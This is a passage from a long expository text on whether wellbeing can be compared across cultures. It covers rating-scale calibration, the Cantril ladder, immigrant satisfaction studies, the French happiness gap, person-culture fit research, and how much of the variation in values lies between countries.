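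Calibration questions avoid this problem by having people rate something that nobody has ideals about. Suppose respondents see two grey patches and rate how dark they are from 0 (white) to 100 (black). The true values are 25 and 75. Maria answers 25 and 75. Jun answers 40 and 60, because he stays away from the ends of scales. His answers fit a simple rule:

Jun's answer = 30 + 0.4 × true value

If Jun then rates his life satisfaction at 58, and he uses numbers the same way for both, his rating on Maria's scale is (58 − 30) / 0.4 = 70. If Maria rates hers at 70, they are equally satisfied, even though their answers differ by 12 points.

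Calibration questions can correct for a general habit of avoiding extremes, but not for modesty, because someone who thinks it boastful to call her own life excellent has no reason to be modest when rating a grey patch. So vignettes probably correct for too much and calibration questions for too little. If both methods gave the same ranking of countries, that ranking would be more trustworthy than one from either method alone.

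### What the Cantril ladder brings to mind

The wording of a question can also direct people to one idea of a good life. The Cantril ladder has a top and a bottom, and people commonly speak of social status in the same terms. In 2024, Nilsson and colleagues asked adults in Britain to describe how they understood the ladder question, and compared their answers with those of people who saw altered versions, such as one without the ladder. The usual wording led people to talk more about wealth and power and less about relationships.

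This matters for comparisons between countries because a question that makes people think of money will favour rich countries. People in a poor village with close families may place themselves low on a ladder of success but be quite satisfied with their lives. But the participants in this experiment were all British, so it can't show whether the wording has the same effect in other countries.

Some evidence suggests that the wording makes little difference to what predicts the answers. In one year, the Gallup World Poll included both the ladder and a question about life satisfaction. According to Helliwell and colleagues, the answers were distributed differently, but the same factors predicted both to a very similar degree. This is hard to reconcile with Padgett and colleagues' finding that relationships and meaning are more closely associated with life satisfaction than with the ladder.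 The two teams used different lists of predictors, and the Gallup questions may not have covered some of what the ladder leaves out.

The choice of question also changes the size of the gaps between countries. Helliwell and colleagues estimate the relationship between national averages as:

average life satisfaction = −0.37 + 1.16 × average ladder score

Two countries that average 4 and 7 on the ladder should therefore average about 4.3 and 7.8 on life satisfaction, a gap of 3.5 points instead of 3. Their order stays the same, but whether one country is "three points happier" depends on which question interviewers asked.

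### What happens to people who move

Data on emigrants can separate some of the explanations, because emigrants leave their country's hospitals, wages and politics but remain shaped by their upbringing. If a country's low score comes from its conditions, emigrants' scores should rise when they move somewhere better, but if it comes from habits or ideals learned in childhood, their scores should stay low, at least for some years.

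Helliwell and colleagues compared immigrants in large Canadian surveys from 2008 to 2014 with people still living in the immigrants' home countries. They began with 56 countries and later extended the comparison to 100, with almost 50,000 immigrants in the larger sample.

| Region of origin | Average life satisfaction there | Average among immigrants in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 5.5 | 7.8 |
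| Southern Asia | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Africa | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Eastern Asia | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Western Europe | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Latin America | 7.7 | 8.2 |

Across the nine regions they studied, the averages in the home countries span 2.2 points, while the averages among immigrants in Canada span only 0.7. The distribution of answers changed too. Immigrants, like people born in Canada, mostly answered 7 or above, and hardly anyone chose a number below 5. Some of the home-country figures date from as early as 1994, when much of Eastern Europe was in economic turmoil, but Helliwell and colleagues found the same pattern in later Gallup data.

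The result for Britain is similar. Helliwell (2018), in *World Happiness Report 2018*, reports on immigrants from 70 countries where he estimates average life satisfaction at 6.24. In Britain these immigrants averaged 7.57, which is about 94% of the way from 6.24 to the overall British average of 7.65. The British survey covers only households, so it leaves out homeless people and prisoners, among others.

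Helliwell also found a correlation of 0.96 between the average scores of immigrants and locally born people across 117 countries. This is less informative than it looks because many people move to a neighbouring country with a similar culture. The comparisons for Canada and Britain are better evidence because each country's immigrants come from very different places.

A relativist could reply that immigrants quickly learn to answer, or to judge their lives, as Canadians do. If so, their scores should drift towards the Canadian average over the years, but Helliwell and colleagues found no trend over the first 20 years after arrival. Newcomers' answers are already close to locals' answers. It is more plausible that their lives improved on arrival than that they replaced lifelong habits or ideals within months, although answering in a new language may change their answers immediately.

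Immigrants' happiness still partly reflects their country of origin, which the *World Happiness Report* calls a footprint effect. Immigrants are a little less happy than locals in the happiest countries and a little happier than locals in the least happy ones. Hajdu and Hajdu (2015), in *The Impact of Culture on Well-Being*, likewise found that among immigrants in the same European country, those from more satisfied countries reported greater satisfaction. They treat the difference as an effect of culture.

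How satisfied people were in their home regions doesn't fully explain the differences among immigrants in Canada. East Asians come from a more satisfied region than Eastern Europeans but report lower satisfaction in Canada, at 7.5 compared with 7.8. Latin Americans have the highest average. Helliwell and colleagues note a similar pattern at home, where East Asians report less satisfaction than their living conditions predict and Latin Americans report more. Immigrants from these regions seem to bring with them something that affects their scores. For East Asians, it could be modesty in answering, a lower ideal of satisfaction, or a real difference in how much they enjoy similar lives.

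### Who migrates

Emigrants are not a random sample of their compatriots, so immigrants may have been unusually cheerful before they left. Canada's points system favours people with degrees and good English or French. Helliwell and colleagues adjusted for education, age, health, work and marital status, but this made little difference.

Temperament is harder to adjust for, but people who told Gallup they would like to move to Canada rated their lives no higher than those who wanted to stay at home, and in some regions they rated them lower. Satisfaction also doesn't rise with years since arrival, as it should if unhappy immigrants were leaving Canada and so raising the average among those who remain.

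People may still move because they expect a particular country to suit them. A woman who dislikes living close to her relatives has more to gain from moving to Toronto than a sister who loves living near them. If people like her are more likely to leave, immigrants' scores show that Canadian life is good for those who choose it, but are weaker evidence of how it would suit those who stay at home. The Migration Policy Institute's *Does Migration Increase Happiness?* describes a partial remedy, which is to compare migrants with similar people who wanted to leave but had not. People who moved within their own region of the world generally rated their lives higher than these would-be migrants did, except in South Asia.

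A lottery is a better remedy, and Helliwell and colleagues describe one studied by Stillman and colleagues, in which Tongans entered a draw for the right to move to New Zealand. Those who moved had better mental health than the comparison group but reported less happiness. Stillman and colleagues did not ask about overall life satisfaction, so their results don't directly contradict the Canadian ones, but they suggest that the large gains may not apply to every measure of wellbeing or every group of migrants. In several European countries, immigrants report lower satisfaction than natives, and some researchers have traced the gap to discrimination, lower-status jobs and weaker social support.

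### The French exception

The strongest evidence for a lasting cultural difference comes from France, where people report less happiness than one would expect from their incomes. Senik used survey answers from about 65,000 people in 13 European countries between 2002 and 2008. After she adjusted for income, work, age and similar factors, people living in France rated their happiness 0.23 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people elsewhere in the sample.

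To find out why, Senik divided the gap into three parts. "Circumstances" are the conditions that everyone in France shares. "Mentality" is what people acquire by growing up and going to school there. "Culture" is what families pass on over generations. Immigrants who arrived as adults share only the circumstances. Their children born in France also share the mentality, and natives share all three. She could estimate each part by comparing these groups with the same groups in other countries.

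Immigrants in France were about as happy as immigrants elsewhere in Europe. If conditions in France explained why the French are less happy than other Europeans, immigrants there should have been less happy too. Senik attributes about 80% of the French gap to mentality and culture. Immigrants who had been to school in France by the age of 10 were less happy than those who had not, and French people living abroad were less happy than other European migrants. The French language doesn't seem to be the cause, since French speakers in Switzerland and Canada are no less happy than their compatriots.

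Senik acknowledges that her "culture" component may also pick up discrimination and the selection of migrants. If the children of immigrants in France are less happy because employers turn them down, for example, her method would count this as an effect of culture. Whether French unhappiness is a puzzle also depends on how happy one expects France to be. Helliwell and colleagues note that in the *World Happiness Report* for 2015, France scored slightly above the level that the report's six factors predicted.

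Senik thinks the French really are less happy, not just harsher in their ratings. She notes that countries rank in a similar order when people are asked about day-to-day emotions, and that the French take more antidepressants and similar drugs than people in other European countries. She also cites France's suicide rate, but this is much weaker evidence. She reports that Finland was the only long-standing Western European country with a comparable rate, and Finland now leads the happiness rankings.

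Senik's findings and the Canadian ones are compatible because they concern gaps of very different sizes. Moving from Eastern Europe to Canada is associated with a 2.3-point difference, ten times the French gap. Conditions can explain most of the difference between poor and rich countries while upbringing explains much of the small difference between France and Belgium. Senik herself attributes much of the shortfall in Germany and Portugal to circumstances.

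### How much culture accounts for

In the OECD working paper *Comparing Happiness across the World*, Exton, Smith and Vandendriessche (2015) tried to estimate the role of culture in more than 150 countries. They first worked out how far people's circumstances could explain each country's happiness score. They then examined the unexplained part using surveys of cultural values, evidence that people in some countries take a more positive view of life in general, and the experiences of migrants.

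They estimate that culture may account for about 20% of the unexplained part of the differences between countries. If circumstances explained three-quarters of the variation in national averages, for example, culture would account for a fifth of the remaining quarter, or 5% of the total. Senik's 80% is also a share of the unexplained part, but only for France.

The estimate covers two things that Exton and colleagues distinguish but could not easily measure separately. Cultural bias is measurement error, such as a custom of choosing low numbers. Cultural impact is a real effect of culture on how people experience their lives. Statisticians should subtract the 20% if it is all bias, but if it is all impact, subtracting it would erase real differences in wellbeing.

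It may also be too low, because culture can affect circumstances. A tradition of trusting strangers may help to produce honest officials and good hospitals, and a calculation like this one would attribute the resulting happiness to the hospitals. An earlier comparison of 40 countries, *Crossnational differences in happiness* (1998), has the same problem. National culture and prosperity were both correlated with happiness, but only prosperity remained so when the analysis included both. This is weak evidence that culture has no effect, because the sample was small and culture and wealth are closely connected in those countries.

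Studies of twins within a single country usually find that growing up in the same surroundings does almost nothing to make people alike in wellbeing. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, suspected that this was because everyone in such a study lives in the same country. They simulated pairs of twins in 157 countries, using each country's average on the Cantril ladder, and found that shared surroundings would account for 16% to 23% of the variation in wellbeing worldwide. But they took the national averages at face value, so a shared habit of giving low answers would count as part of the surroundings, just as a war would.

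### Why better measurement leaves the ideals in dispute

Researchers can separate the effects of conditions from those of upbringing fairly well by following migrants, but they have more trouble separating the different influences migrants bring with them. Calibration questions can detect a general habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, and invariance tests can find statements that people in different countries interpret differently. Any differences that remain may reflect ideals, modesty about oneself, or real differences in how people feel. Interviews and questions about ideals can help narrow down the explanation.

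Suppose researchers could completely separate the effects of conditions, answering habits and ideals on survey answers. They might learn that a man in Osaka wants a calm life and to be no happier than his neighbours, that a man in Toronto wants to enjoy himself as much as he can, and that each is two-thirds of the way to the life he wants. They would still not know whether one of the men has a better idea of how to live. Comparing how much the two men enjoy themselves would judge the man in Osaka by the other man's ideal.

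The evidence from migration has the same limit. A rise in an immigrant's satisfaction very probably means her life has improved by her own standards, but people can still disagree about whether satisfaction is the right standard.

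## Whether living by the local ideal makes people better off

If a man in Osaka lives calmly because the people around him think calm is best, he will probably be satisfied with himself. His satisfaction is weak evidence that calm is good for him, because he judges his life by the ideal he follows. A better test would use outcomes that don't depend on the ideal, such as how often he falls ill. If people who live by their local ideal do better on those outcomes too, the ideal affects more than their opinions of their own lives.

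Even a clear benefit to health would have two possible explanations. Relativists would say that a calm life is good for people raised to value calm. But the benefit may instead come from fitting in, wherever people live, because neighbours help those who fit in and make life difficult for those who don't. In that case everyone needs acceptance, and people in Osaka get it by being calm.

### What predicts satisfaction in different countries

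In 1999, Oishi and colleagues found that the predictors of life satisfaction vary with a country's wealth and individualism. The effect of wealth is compatible with universalism, since a little more money does more for people who have little. The effect of individualism is more useful to relativists, and *Four Fundamental Distinctions in Conceptions of Wellbeing Across Cultures* (Joshanloo, Van de Vliert and Jose, 2021) collects many later findings like it. In the United States, self-esteem predicted wellbeing better than harmony in relationships did, while in Hong Kong harmony was the better predictor. Across 19 countries, valuing pleasure was more closely linked to happiness where people were more individualist. Across 147 countries, how often people felt good or bad mattered less to their life satisfaction in religious and traditional societies than in secular ones.

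Most of these findings are circular in the same way as the calm man's satisfaction. A woman in Hong Kong who thinks harmony makes a life good will rate her own life partly by its harmony, so harmony will predict her rating. This shows what her standard is, but not whether having it makes her better off.

Joshanloo and colleagues also describe two studies that come closer to a real test, both with Asian Americans and European Americans. In one, people wrote about bad experiences, and the researchers tracked their symptoms of anxiety and depression. European Americans did better if their writing put them in a good light, and Asian Americans if they wrote about improving themselves. In the other, distressed participants reflected on themselves in one of these two ways. Their mood and physical responses recovered more when the reflection suited their cultural background.

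All these participants lived in the United States, so the Asian Americans' advantage can't have come from fitting in with the majority. This slightly favours relativism. But people may do better with a method they have practised. A universalist can say that everyone needs to recover from setbacks and that families teach different ways of doing it.

### Trying to be happy

Americans who try hard to be happy tend to be less happy, and in American experiments, people told to pursue happiness reported worse moods than others. In *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being*, Ford, Dmitrieva and colleagues (2015) suspected that this was peculiar to individualist countries. Where people see happiness as something shared with others, wanting it might lead them to spend more time with family and friends, which would make them happier.

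They surveyed 786 people, mostly students, and asked how much they agreed with statements such as that their lives are meaningful only if they feel happy most of the time. They also asked whether happiness meant things like helping others or keeping in touch with friends. They measured wellbeing by combining life satisfaction, scores on Ryff's scale, the balance of good and bad feelings, and freedom from symptoms of depression.

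| Region | Participants | Pursuing happiness and wellbeing | Pursuing happiness and defining it socially | Defining happiness socially and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 307 | −0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Germany | 91 | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| Russia | 184 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| East Asia (Japan and Taiwan) | 204 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

These figures are correlations. The American figure of −0.26 means that the pursuit of happiness accounts for about 7% of the variation in wellbeing, and the first German figure could easily be zero.

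The East Asian result may come from combining Japanese and Taiwanese participants. The Taiwanese scored 1.27 points higher than the Japanese on pursuing happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, and also scored much higher on wellbeing. As with Tay and Diener's regions, pooling groups with different averages itself produces a correlation. Ford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25, but the averages and spreads they report would produce one of about 0.31 even if pursuing happiness had nothing to do with wellbeing within either group. So unless they removed the difference in averages first, the correlation within Japan and within Taiwan must be, on average, around zero or slightly negative.

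The researchers found no reliable difference between the relationships in the two places, but this could also happen if neither place had a relationship. However, controlling for age barely changed their main results, even though the Taiwanese participants averaged 34 years old and the Japanese 20. The Russian result is safer because the participants from Moscow and Tomsk had similar average ages.

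The results in the last column of the table are the most consistent, and they support universalism. People who thought of happiness in terms of other people reported higher wellbeing in all four regions, and the strength of this link did not differ reliably between regions. Culture seems to affect whether people who want happiness seek each other out, but company appears to help people in all four regions. Differences in how people define happiness can explain only part of the contrast between regions, since it remained after Ford and colleagues took those definitions into account. More recent research has also found the downside of valuing happiness mainly in Western countries, such as the United States and Britain.

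This study used only self-report questionnaires, so it can't settle whether the local way of pursuing happiness has benefits beyond how people see their lives.

### Bad moods and physical health

Research on negative feelings comes closer to measuring independent outcomes. In two related surveys, Midlife in the United States and the Survey of Midlife Development in Japan, 1,741 American and 988 Japanese adults reported how often in the past 30 days they had felt ten negative emotions, such as loneliness, shame and anger. In both countries, people who felt these emotions more often did worse on all six measures of health and wellbeing, even after researchers adjusted for positive feelings and demographic differences.

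Four of the six links were stronger in the United States: those with the number of chronic illnesses, difficulty with physical tasks such as carrying groceries, psychological wellbeing and self-esteem. The links with overall health and life satisfaction, each measured by a single question, did not differ reliably between the two countries.

The researchers' explanation is that Americans tend to regard bad feelings as harmful and as their own responsibility, so feeling sad gives them a second thing to feel bad about. In Japan, people more often see such feelings as passing, as part of a situation, and sometimes as a reason for others to come closer. The researchers could not test this explanation because no large representative survey had then asked people what they thought about negative feelings.

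Poor measurement probably doesn't explain the difference. If Japanese participants had described their feelings less accurately, all six links should have been weaker, but two were not. Their answers about feelings also varied more than the Americans' did, which would tend to strengthen a correlation. It is harder to rule out that illness causes the bad moods, and that it does so more in a country where people expect to be healthy.

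Blood tests and hormone measurements avoid the problems of self-reported health, but they don't establish cause. In 2013, Miyamoto and colleagues found that Americans with more negative feelings had more interleukin-6, a substance involved in inflammation, but Japanese people with more negative feelings did not. *Feeling Bad Is Not Always Unhealthy*, by Park, Kitayama and colleagues, found that the link between negative feelings and the daily pattern of the stress hormone cortisol also depended on culture. Miyamoto worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

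Jiah Yoo and colleagues found a similar contrast between the United States and Japan in how positive feelings relate to blood lipids (Medical Xpress, *Link between positive emotions and health depends on culture*, 2017). Their research can show only correlation (CNN, 2017).

A comparison of just two countries leaves many other possible explanations. The journalist Emma Young suggests in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that Americans and Japanese people may differ in how well they regulate their emotions rather than in what they think of them. Unhappy Americans may also eat, drink or smoke more than unhappy Japanese people, which would affect their blood whatever either group thought about sadness.

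The best evidence that attitudes matter comes from differences between individuals. *When Bad Moods May Not be so Bad* (Luong, Wrzus and Wagner, 2016) found that negative feelings are less strongly linked to health in people who value those feelings. If attitudes explain the difference, an American who accepts her bad moods may be as well protected as someone in Kyoto, and culture matters mainly because it influences what people think about their feelings.

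These studies support a modest relativism about causes, because the same feeling seems to do different amounts of harm in different places. They do not show that sadness is harmless anywhere, since in Japan too, people who felt bad more often were less healthy. The psychiatrist Tooru Takahashi told *The New York Times* in 2004 that it had never occurred to Japanese psychiatrists to try to remove melancholy, because they had never thought of it as bad. Some Japanese people who often felt bad may have gone without help they needed because the people around them regarded their state as natural.

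### Matching the people around you

Other psychologists have tested directly whether people benefit from resembling their compatriots. Fulmer, Gelfand and colleagues (2010), in *On "Feeling Right" in Cultural Contexts*, began with extraversion. Extraverts tend to be happier than introverts in most countries, and Fulmer and colleagues expected this advantage to be larger where more people are extraverted, reasoning that people find it reassuring to be around others like themselves.

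In a sample of 6,224 people from 26 societies, extraversion was more strongly linked to well-being in societies where people were more extraverted on average. This held for life satisfaction, recent positive emotions and general happiness, after allowing for individualism. A second data set, covering up to 1,107 people in nine countries, showed a similar pattern for self-esteem, with extraversion and with two other traits connected with eagerness and getting things done.

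The effects were small. Taking account of a country's extraversion reduced the unexplained variance by between 3% and 6%. Japanese participants rated themselves the least extraverted of all 26 groups, yet extraversion correlated with life satisfaction at 0.26 in Japan, the same as in the United States. Extraverts in Japan therefore tended to be more satisfied than introverts, the opposite of what we would expect if fitting in were all that mattered. Fulmer and colleagues had predicted only that a match would strengthen the benefits of extraversion, and extraversion looks like a universal advantage whose size varies a little from place to place.

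The pattern for religion is similar. Vogel, Hanel and colleagues (2025), in *When Reality Meets Perception*, analysed answers from 10,195 people in 24 countries. Their estimates imply that someone one standard deviation more religious than her compatriots would score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on wellbeing in a very religious country, but only about 0.08 higher in a fairly secular one. Religious people's advantage was smaller where they fitted in less well, but it didn't reverse.

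Vogel and colleagues also asked people how religious they thought their compatriots were. Religious people gained from living in a religious country only if they recognised that it was religious. People whose religiosity actually matched their country's had better relationships and higher life satisfaction, while those who perceived a match had better mood. The researchers suggest that an actual match brings more support and fewer conflicts, while a perceived match brings a sense of belonging and of being right. Neither explanation requires that religion itself be better for people in religious countries. The study's measure of wellbeing included physical health, but only as self-reported.

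These correlations could arise partly because contented people conform more easily. Vogel, Gebauer and Hegner's *On the inner workings of the person–culture match effect on well-being* (2026) reports the first experiments on the question, with 1,251 participants. A match improved wellbeing, but only for people who considered their culture central to who they were, and only if the match was with their own culture. The results were more consistent for mood and overall wellbeing than for life satisfaction or self-esteem. Researchers can't assign people to a new culture, so experiments provide little evidence about the effects of a lifetime of not fitting in.

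How much people benefit from resembling their compatriots depends on their personality. In 2020, Gebauer, Eck and colleagues tested this with self-reports from 2,672,820 people in 102 countries and other people's descriptions of 850,877 people in 61 countries. Agreeable and anxious people benefited more. People who were assertive but cared little about closeness to others did not benefit, and those who were disagreeable, emotionally stable, open, outgoing and conscientious were somewhat worse off when they resembled their compatriots.

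This research suggests that fitting in benefits many people slightly, but not everyone. It is weak evidence for relativism, because most of the findings are what we would expect if people everywhere liked to be accepted and local ideals had no further importance.

### Fitting into a harmful role

Living up to a local ideal can leave people worse off in some ways, even when nobody is oppressed. Joshanloo and colleagues cite the psychologist Eunkook Suh's argument that people in East Asia focus closely on what others think of them and less on their own inner lives, and that this partly explains why they report less happiness than their countries' wealth would predict. The same habit may help them get along with each other.

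The disadvantages are more serious when a culture expects some people to live worse than others. The town discussed earlier expects widows to live in seclusion. A widow who stays indoors has her neighbours' respect, and they bring her food, but she gets little exercise and rarely sees a doctor. A widow who goes out loses her neighbours' help, including when she is ill. Suppose their lives, and that of a widow in a town with no such rule, have the following scores on scales from 0 to 10.

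| | Support from others | Health |
|---|---|---|
| The town demands seclusion and she complies | 8 | 4 |
| The town demands seclusion and she goes out | 2 | 3 |
| The town has no such rule and she goes out | 8 | 7 |

A researcher who surveyed only the first town would find that widows who live by the local ideal do better on both measures. But even the health comparison depends on the town's attitudes, because the widow who goes out is unhealthy as a result of her neighbours punishing her. So health isn't the independent test it was supposed to be, even though it doesn't presuppose the ideal. The comparison shows that a widow does better by complying than by defying her neighbours, but not that seclusion is good for her. Seclusion leaves her three points less healthy than the third widow.

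She may also have an adaptive preference for seclusion, but the difficulty would arise even if she disliked it and answered every question accurately.

A relativist could object that the table leaves out the secluded widow's honour, a good that exists only within the town's practice. That is fair, and abolishing the rule would mean losing something of value. But someone has to decide whether the honour is worth three points of health. Appealing to the town's ideal to decide this would assume what the relativist is trying to show, and the widow seems to have a better claim to decide than the neighbours who enforce the rule.

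The studies of personality and religion can't settle the question either, because they measure how closely people resemble the average person in their country, and cultures expect different things of different people. Where most people are assertive, custom may still require servants to be meek, so a meek servant would count as a mismatch even though she fits her role well. A widow could match her country's average in every trait and still break the rules for widows.

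Gebauer and colleagues' results suggest a reason for concern. If agreeable and anxious people also gain the most from approval in a subordinate role, they would have the most to lose by leaving it, however much it harmed them. Low status may also make emotions more harmful. *Anger Expression and Ill Health in Japan and the United States* (Kitayama et al., 2015) cites research, mostly on Western populations, that links anger to poor health, especially among people with little education or a poor childhood. Neither finding is about people whose culture assigns them an inferior place, so applying them to such people is speculative.

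Nussbaum's test, which looks at what widows choose once they are free to live differently, would be more informative. If most then went out, they had probably stayed in for approval. If some still stayed in and remained well, that would be better evidence that they valued seclusion for itself.

The woman who turned down a job abroad raises the same question in a milder form. If her parents would have stopped speaking to her if she had left, she may well be healthier for having stayed, but she might have been even better off leaving with their blessing.

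## How much people differ within and between cultures

Suppose a careers adviser knows only the home country of the woman who stayed with her parents. If relativists are right, this should help the adviser judge whether staying was good for her. How much it helps depends on how much people within her country differ from one another, compared with how much country averages differ. If her compatriots disagree about family and ambition nearly as much as people worldwide do, the adviser learns very little about her from knowing her country.

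### The share of variation between countries

Statisticians measure how much people differ by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They can divide it into two parts:

total variance = variance within countries + variance between country averages

The variance in Peruvians' and Danes' answers would lie entirely between the two countries if all Peruvians gave one answer and all Danes another, and entirely within them if both countries had the same average.

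Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined answers to three different questionnaires about people's values. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The others covered representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and they conclude that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. Values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence, the three needs in Ryan and Deci's theory, ranked high everywhere, with little disagreement between people. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for an outlook that members of a culture share. This exception is relevant to the woman's choice, which was partly about how far to go along with her parents' expectations.

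One objection is that people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. A man who values obedience more than most Americans do may give it a middling score because his neighbours value it even more. Real differences between countries would then disappear from the data. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both this and differences in how people use rating scales as explanations for their results.

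Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of four values that the researcher Geert Hofstede popularized: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, competitiveness as opposed to care for others, and discomfort with uncertainty. Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance in these values, and differences within countries accounted for the rest.

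Each data point behind these percentages was the average of a sample. Averaging removes most of the differences between the people in a sample, so country would account for an even smaller share of the variance between individuals. Taras and colleagues mention that Hofstede himself put this share at 4.2% for the answers to his survey.

The share of variance that country accounts for also depends on the topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, analysed answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to 243 World Values Survey questions. On average, country accounted for about 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for science and technology. How important people considered their families hardly depended on country. This counts against the view that family matters much more to people in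 collectivist countries, although people who agree that family is very important can still differ in what they would give up for it.

### Predicting one person from a country's average

Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variance in a weight, such as how much satisfaction counts relative to family harmony in the weighted model. If the adviser doesn't know where someone comes from, the best guess is the world average, and the typical error is one standard deviation. If the adviser guesses the country's average instead, 90% of the variance remains, so the typical error falls by only 5%, to about 0.95 standard deviations (the square root of 0.9).

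| Share of variance between countries | Typical error when guessing the country's average | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.98 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 11% |
| 31% | 0.83 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 50% |

Using the local average instead of the world average can change the advice even if it reduces error only slightly. With the scores used earlier, someone in the woman's position does better to leave if her weight for satisfaction is above 0.6. Suppose people's weights follow a bell curve with a world average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and country again accounts for 10% of the variance. In a country where the average is 0.50, advice based on either average would be to stay, which is wrong for about 24% of people. In a country where the average is 0.65, advice based on the world average would still be to stay, which is wrong for 64%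 of people, while advice based on the local average would be to leave, which is wrong for 36%.

So knowing the culture helps considerably in the second country, although only about one country in fifty would have an average that high. Even there, more than a third of people would get bad advice, much of which the adviser could avoid by asking them what they care about.

Surveys may understate the role of culture, because some of the variance within countries is random error, which mostly cancels out in national averages. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variance in answers, and half of the other 90% is random error. Country then accounts for 10/55, or about 18%, of the real variance, and the remaining 82% is within countries. This correction could matter for the World Values Survey, which measures several values with a single question each. Answering habits shared within a country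 can instead make the role of culture look larger than it is.

### How far two countries overlap

Psychologists usually report the gap between two groups' averages. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, argue that they should also report how far the groups overlap. If each country's answers form a bell curve, the overlap is the share of the area under one curve that also lies under the other. For two curves with the same spread, whose averages are d standard deviations apart:

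overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a gap of half a standard deviation, Φ(−0.25) is about 0.40, so the overlap is about 80%. A gap of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large, still leaves an overlap of 69%.

On average, Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, by about half a standard deviation. Someone guessing from one person's answer which of the two countries it came from would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

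Hanel and colleagues compared 60 countries in pairs on 22 topics, including values, trust and moral attitudes, using answers from 86,272 people. On average, the answers from two countries overlapped by 84%, and their means were 0.39 standard deviations apart. That gap is about the same size as the one Hornsey and colleagues found between the personal ideals of people in holistic and other cultures. If national averages also follow a bell curve, a typical gap of 0.39 implies that differences between countries account for roughly 11% of the variance, so the 10% in the example above is realistic.

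Some pairs of countries overlap much less on particular topics. For attitudes to matters such as abortion and homosexuality, the lowest overlap between two countries was 6%. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more justifiable, the average was 1.63 in Pakistan and 6.69 in the Netherlands. A relativist could say that cultures need to differ this much on only a few things, if those things matter a lot to people's lives. But these answers are about what is morally acceptable, and they don't show whether a gay man in Lahore would gain less from a loving relationship than a gay man in Amsterdam.

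Taras and colleagues doubt that country is the best way to group people. In their data, people's acceptance of unequal power was more closely related to their occupation than to their country, and individualism seemed to depend mostly on personal and national wealth. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

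Hanel and colleagues, by contrast, found that country divided people more than any other category they tested, though they did not test occupation. Income groups overlapped by 96% on average, as did education groups, while men and women overlapped by 97% and religious denominations by about 90%. Their evidence is better for judging individuals because they used individual answers, not averages of samples. Several of the groupings that did well in the other analysis, such as economic freedom and corruption, are also features of countries. A person's country seems to be a weak guide to her values, but a better one than her income or education.

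The way researchers present cultural differences may make them look larger than they are. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people graphs of two imaginary groups and asked how similar the groups were, from 0 to 100. When the true overlap was 80%, people who saw overlapping bell curves gave an average answer of 78, while people who saw a bar chart of the group averages gave an average answer of 65. Psychologists often present such results in bar charts of this kind.

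### Which life people would choose

Most of these surveys are about values in general. *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (Oishi, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reports what people in nine countries said when asked more directly about the life they wanted. Participants rated how much they valued a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich life, then chose the one they would have if they could have only one. Guideposts' *What Is Happiness to You?* puts the number of participants at 3,728, and describes happiness in terms of comfort, safety and stability, and meaning in terms of service and purpose. Scientific American describes a psychologically rich life as full of new and surprising experiences and intense emotions, which are rarely boring but are sometimes neither pleasant nor meaningful.

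Quartz's *What does a good life look like* reports that the happy life was the most popular choice in all nine countries. In Germany, 17% of people chose the psychologically rich life, compared with 16% in Japan, Korea and India, and 7% in Singapore. It was no more popular in Western or wealthier countries than elsewhere, so it doesn't seem to be something people start to want once they are well off.

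Germans were more than twice as likely as Singaporeans to choose a psychologically rich life, but only 17% of Germans chose it. In a sample with equal numbers from each country, nationality would account for only about 2% of the variance in who chose it, because the great majority in both countries chose something else. About one person in six in Japan would give up both a happy and a meaningful life for a psychologically rich one, so a relativist who took Japan's ideal from the most popular answer would again face the problem of dissenters.

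Making people choose one kind of life may exaggerate this disagreement. *A psychologically rich life* (2021) presents evidence that happiness, meaning and psychological richness are distinct but related, so many people could have a good deal of all three. A forced choice also records the same answer from someone who slightly prefers a happy life and someone who cares only about happiness.

It is also unclear how far people who choose a happy life agree about what happiness is. A woman might think of it as being on good terms with her family, and a man might think of it as enjoying himself. Both would choose the happy life, but they want different things. This is why some researchers study lay definitions of happiness, or what ordinary people take the word to mean. Krys and colleagues, citing Delle Fave and colleagues (2016), suggest that some people and cultures may emphasize family and close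 relationships more than happiness.

Some people may not have a definition of a happy life. Krys and colleagues mention a Japanese adult who, when the psychologist Hidefumi Hitokoto asked whether he was happy, replied, "I never thought about such a thing in my whole life." He could still have ticked "a happy life" on a questionnaire. The nine-country results are therefore better evidence that people everywhere like the idea of a happy life than that they agree on what it involves.

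### Why small average differences may still matter

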